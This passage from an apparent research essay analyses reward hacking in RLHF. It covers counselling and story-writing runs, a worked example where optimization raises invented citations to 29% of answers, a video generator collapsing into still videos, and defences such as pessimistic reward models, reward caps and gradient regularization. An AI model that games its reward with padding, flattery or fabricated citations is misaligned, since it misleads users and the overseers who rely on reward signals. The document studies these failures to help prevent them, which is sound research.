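The counselling experiment shows that fluent text can earn too much reward. When the model was trained with the learned reward alone, its score on an external benchmark of counselling quality peaked at 3.69, then averaged 3.39 over the last quarter of training, while the learned reward kept rising. Baldo and colleagues identified 20 patterns that the reward model appeared to reward, including stacked questions and questions with two ready-made options. More than 90% of the final model's replies contained at least one of these patterns, and the average reply contained more than four. They didn't compute likelihoods or reconstruction errors for these replies, so it is a plausible guess, but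 still a guess, that such scores would flag them.

### Outputs that the policy can reach

Reinforcement learning can reinforce only outputs that the policy sometimes produces. The counselling and story-writing runs each sampled 102,400 responses (512 per step for 200 steps). A behaviour whose probability stayed at one in a million per response would have had about a 10% chance of appearing at all. Training can still reach rare outputs through intermediate steps that each earn slightly more reward, but an arbitrary string of tokens has no such steps leading to it.

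This limit protects more against unusual exploits than common ones. With best-of-8, a response type with a probability of one in a million is among the candidates about eight times in a million, while a false claim that appears in 10% of responses is among them 57% of the time. Language models produce padding, flattery and false statements without any search, so even a small search can find them.

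### When optimization favours the bad outputs

Even a reachable, overrated output with a normal score may lose to good outputs whose scores are as good or better. Consider a reference model that gives no citation in 92% of its answers, a real one in 2% and an invented one in 6%. The reward model adds 1 for any citation, and the regularizer gives all three kinds of answer the same score. With a KL penalty of weight 0.5, the best policy multiplies the relative probability of each answer with a citation by e², or about 7.4. Invented citations then appear in 29% of answers and real ones in 10%.

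If a real citation is worth 1, no citation 0.5 and an invented one 0, average quality falls from 0.48 to 0.40. If the starting shares are swapped, so that 6% of answers have real citations and 2% have invented ones, the same optimization raises quality from 0.52 to 0.60. The blind spot and the reward are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on which kind of citation the model was more likely to produce before optimization.

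Motwani and colleagues derive a formula that covers both cases. Let b be the strength of optimization, which is one divided by the weight of the KL penalty, and let the policy be proportional to π_ref(y)·e^(b·R(y)), where R is whatever the policy maximizes. As b increases, the average true quality Q changes at the rate

Cov(Q, R)

where the covariance is over the current policy's outputs. Quality rises as long as better outputs tend to have a higher R, and starts to fall when this relationship reverses. For a penalized reward R = r − λs, the rate is

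Cov(Q, r) − λ·Cov(Q, s)

A penalty therefore helps directly if high-scoring outputs tend to have low quality among those the policy currently produces. On ordinary answers, CARP's near-chance agreement with human choices suggests that Cov(Q, s) is close to zero. Using Caution's error alone improved accuracy on reasoning tasks, so the covariance was negative for that score.

Both results describe responses from an unoptimized model, and the covariance can change sign as optimization changes the policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, which analyses the same problem, derives the difference in true reward between the best policy for an imperfect reward and the best policy for the true one. Theory can describe when premise 4 holds, but showing that it holds for a particular regularizer requires measurements on an optimized policy.

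### A video generator anchored to real data

An experiment with video comes close to such a measurement. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter video generator against a frozen reward model, which scores compressed and partly denoised videos. Without further restrictions, the videos began to blur at about step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

Another run also kept the generator's original training loss on real videos, as an anchor. This loss mixes a real video x₀ with noise x₁,

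x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

and measures the squared error of the network's prediction of x₁ − x₀. Since x₀ = x_t − t(x₁ − x₀), a correct prediction is enough to reconstruct the real video. The anchored run developed as follows:

| Step | Learned reward | Motion | Image quality | Consistency of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
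| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The anchor slowed the damage but didn't prevent it. The videos became nearly still, which may also explain the higher consistency, because a subject that doesn't move tends to look the same from frame to frame. In a different fixed-reward run, the motion score was still 67.06 at step 500, but image quality had fallen to 60.01, so the damage differed between runs.

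This evidence about reconstruction penalties is indirect because the anchor measures error only on real videos. The generator can keep that error low while producing still videos. The result does show that a model can hack a reward without losing its ability to reconstruct normal data.

A penalty on the generated videos themselves might have done better. Su and colleagues found that generated videos soon moved to a separate region of the reward model's feature space, where they were almost linearly separable from real ones. The reward model didn't penalize this shift, but a detector trained on the features of real videos could probably have flagged it, so on this point the experiment is evidence against the inheritance claim.

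Language models shouldn't collapse as quickly. Su and colleagues attribute the speed of the collapse to continuous inputs, the lack of a decoder between the generator and the reward model, and gradients that pass through only one denoising step. A language model usually learns from scores given to finished texts, which are made of discrete tokens.

### Retraining the reward model on discovered hacks

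If a policy's outputs reveal the reward model's errors, a developer could correct them and train again. Baldo and colleagues tested this in counselling. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which a response with none of the discovered patterns is preferred to one with at least one, and added these to about 30,000 original comparisons. A policy trained on the new reward model also hacked it. Benchmark quality rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the patterns found this time were new.

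The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on test comparisons, 78.48% before and 78.61% after. Accuracy on ordinary pairs therefore did not indicate what a policy would do. This matters for CARP because its main evidence is benchmark accuracy.

Baldo and colleagues propose updating the penalties during training instead. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 responses with their rewards and can add one description of a suspicious pattern. A smaller model then checks every response, and each pattern it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. Late in training, counselling quality averaged 3.84 instead of 3.39, and the creative writing score was 60.8 instead of 56.0.

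None of these runs used a reconstruction penalty. They are direct evidence that policies find fluent outputs with inflated rewards and that other errors remain after known ones are removed. The part of the inheritance claim specific to these regularizers is that such outputs would have a normal reconstruction error, and the runs don't show whether that is true.

### Defences that change the outcome

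The simplest defence is to optimize less. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell, even though performance on that criterion kept improving. They therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and rewarded the model for writing stories that won comparisons with its other stories. Quality kept improving past 1,000 steps, the repetition index fell to 7.52, and human judges preferred the stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Choosing when to stop or switch requires a measure of quality that the policy isn't optimizing.

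A cap on the reward also limits optimization. In the diagonal example, a cap at 2 removes any reason to move beyond (1, 1). However, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that a simple cap treats excellent and acceptable responses alike, and sometimes gives worse results than no cap. A cap also does nothing about a false answer whose reward is within the normal range.

Updating the detector keeps it fitted to the policy's current outputs. Su and colleagues' method, CoRe, updates the reward model's final layers up to ten times for every generator update, training them to rank good real videos above both generated videos and poor real ones. Su and colleagues argue that without the poor real videos, the reward model would learn to judge whether a video looks real instead of whether it is good. Any anomaly score is limited by the same confusion between realism and quality.

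Updating the reward model wasn't enough by itself. In one run with updates, the motion score still fell from 83.72 at step 350 to 16.67 at step 450. CoRe prevented this collapse by capping the generator's reward at that of a matching real video and adding a penalty that grows as the generated video's features move away from the real video's. At step 600 the motion score was 86.72, though image quality was 64.40, below the original 67.91. This is evidence that a feature-based regularizer applied to generated outputs can help during training, but the comparison doesn't separate the penalty's effect from the cap's.

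Combining scores can also compensate for what each one misses. In the diagonal example, adding a KL penalty keeps the policy from moving arbitrarily far along the diagonal. The normal points have a variance of 1/12 in each coordinate. If a Gaussian with that variance approximates their positions along the diagonal, moving the average by m in both coordinates gives a KL divergence of 6m² nats. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the policy maximizes 2m − 0.6m², which peaks at m ≈ 1.7. This puts the average at about (2.2, 2.2), still outside the normal data.

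*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why combining several reward models reduces reward hacking. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that such combinations don't eliminate it. Combining scores helps least with fluent falsehoods, because each score in the table is likely to miss them.

Pessimistic reward training changes the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from an ordinary reward model and continue training it to minimize, in equivalent form,

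L_preference(r) + λ·(E_best-of-n[r] − E_ref[r])

The first term keeps the reward model consistent with human comparisons. The second lowers the reward of the responses that best-of-n currently selects, relative to responses from a reference policy. This second term resembles the normalized autoencoder, which searches for inputs with low reconstruction error and raises the error on them.

On a summarization task, the win rate of best-of-n responses against human summaries rose from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the original distribution but still performed about as well as leading methods or better, so a large KL divergence doesn't necessarily mean reward hacking.

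Their guarantee covers only policies whose responses are well represented in the comparison data. In the diagonal example, best-of-n draws its candidates from the normal points, which don't include (100, 100), so nothing in training directly lowers the reward there. Training also can't selectively lower the reward for a false answer if the human comparisons don't distinguish it from a true one.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues penalize the squared size of the policy's gradient. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward. The method outperformed a KL penalty in several experiments, including one where the policy would otherwise have fooled a language-model judge. But the researchers say they don't show whether it avoids flat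 regions where the reward is wrong. A reward model that consistently approves of a certain false belief could create such a region. In the diagonal example, the reward has the same slope everywhere, so this penalty would be constant and have no effect.

### CARP, caution and InfoRM against the four premises

CARP has the best-documented blind spot, on-topic falsehoods, but this can affect a policy only through the reward model learning to reproduce the score. It may learn to do so only weakly, since Lu and colleagues appear to use the score term only in the second of two training passes. CARP probably won't prevent fluent falsehoods, but no experiment shows that it makes them more common.

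The evidence on caution mostly counts against the claim that reward-model regularizers miss the same outputs, because low reconstruction error tended to accompany correct answers. However, this evidence covers only best-of-N sampling on reasoning problems. Yu and colleagues design the penalized reward to stay below the true reward for every response, but a wrong solution with a high reward and low reconstruction error violates that condition. They expect their results to extend to safety tasks but haven't tested this.

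InfoRM measures how extreme a code is, which reconstruction error ignores, so it doesn't share the autoencoder's most characteristic failure. But even when it detects an extreme code, the penalty can be too small to stop the policy. Along the diagonal, the distance increases by about 3.5 for each unit that both coordinates move, so a penalty with λ = 0.1 subtracts about 0.35 while the reward adds 2. The penalty did work against familiar hacks in the policies that Miao and colleagues trained, which is stronger evidence than exists for CARP or caution. Like those two, InfoRM may miss fluent falsehoods, but for a different reason than an autoencoder misses (100, 100).

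### An experiment that would settle the matter

The most direct test would recreate the two versions of the diagonal example in a language model. A developer would train two reward models on the same comparisons and plant one known error in each. For CARP, one reward model could overrate invented citations, which the score probably misses, and the other could overrate off-topic answers, which it should detect. The planted bonuses should be the same size, and the two behaviours should be equally common in the reference model. For caution and InfoRM, the developer would first have to measure which flaws leave the score unchanged.

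The next step is to train policies on each reward model with and without the regularizer, at several matched values of KL divergence and with several random seeds. CARP needs two versions, one with its trained reward model and one that subtracts λs directly. A further control with scores shuffled among responses to the same prompt would separate the effect of the information in the score from the general effect of a weaker reward. The questions should have checkable answers, so that measuring true quality doesn't require another learned judge.

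At each checkpoint, the developer would collect bad responses with inflated rewards and measure the share that score below the 95th percentile of normal responses. If the inheritance claim is right, this share should rise during training with the regularizer, and rise more than without it, while true quality falls and the penalized reward increases. The regularizer should also suppress off-topic drift but not invented citations. If the penalty suppressed both, or if the share stayed flat under strong optimization, the claim would be wrong for that regularizer. About 430 bad responses per group would distinguish a share of 5% from one of 10% with 80% power, so most of the effort would go into training the policies.
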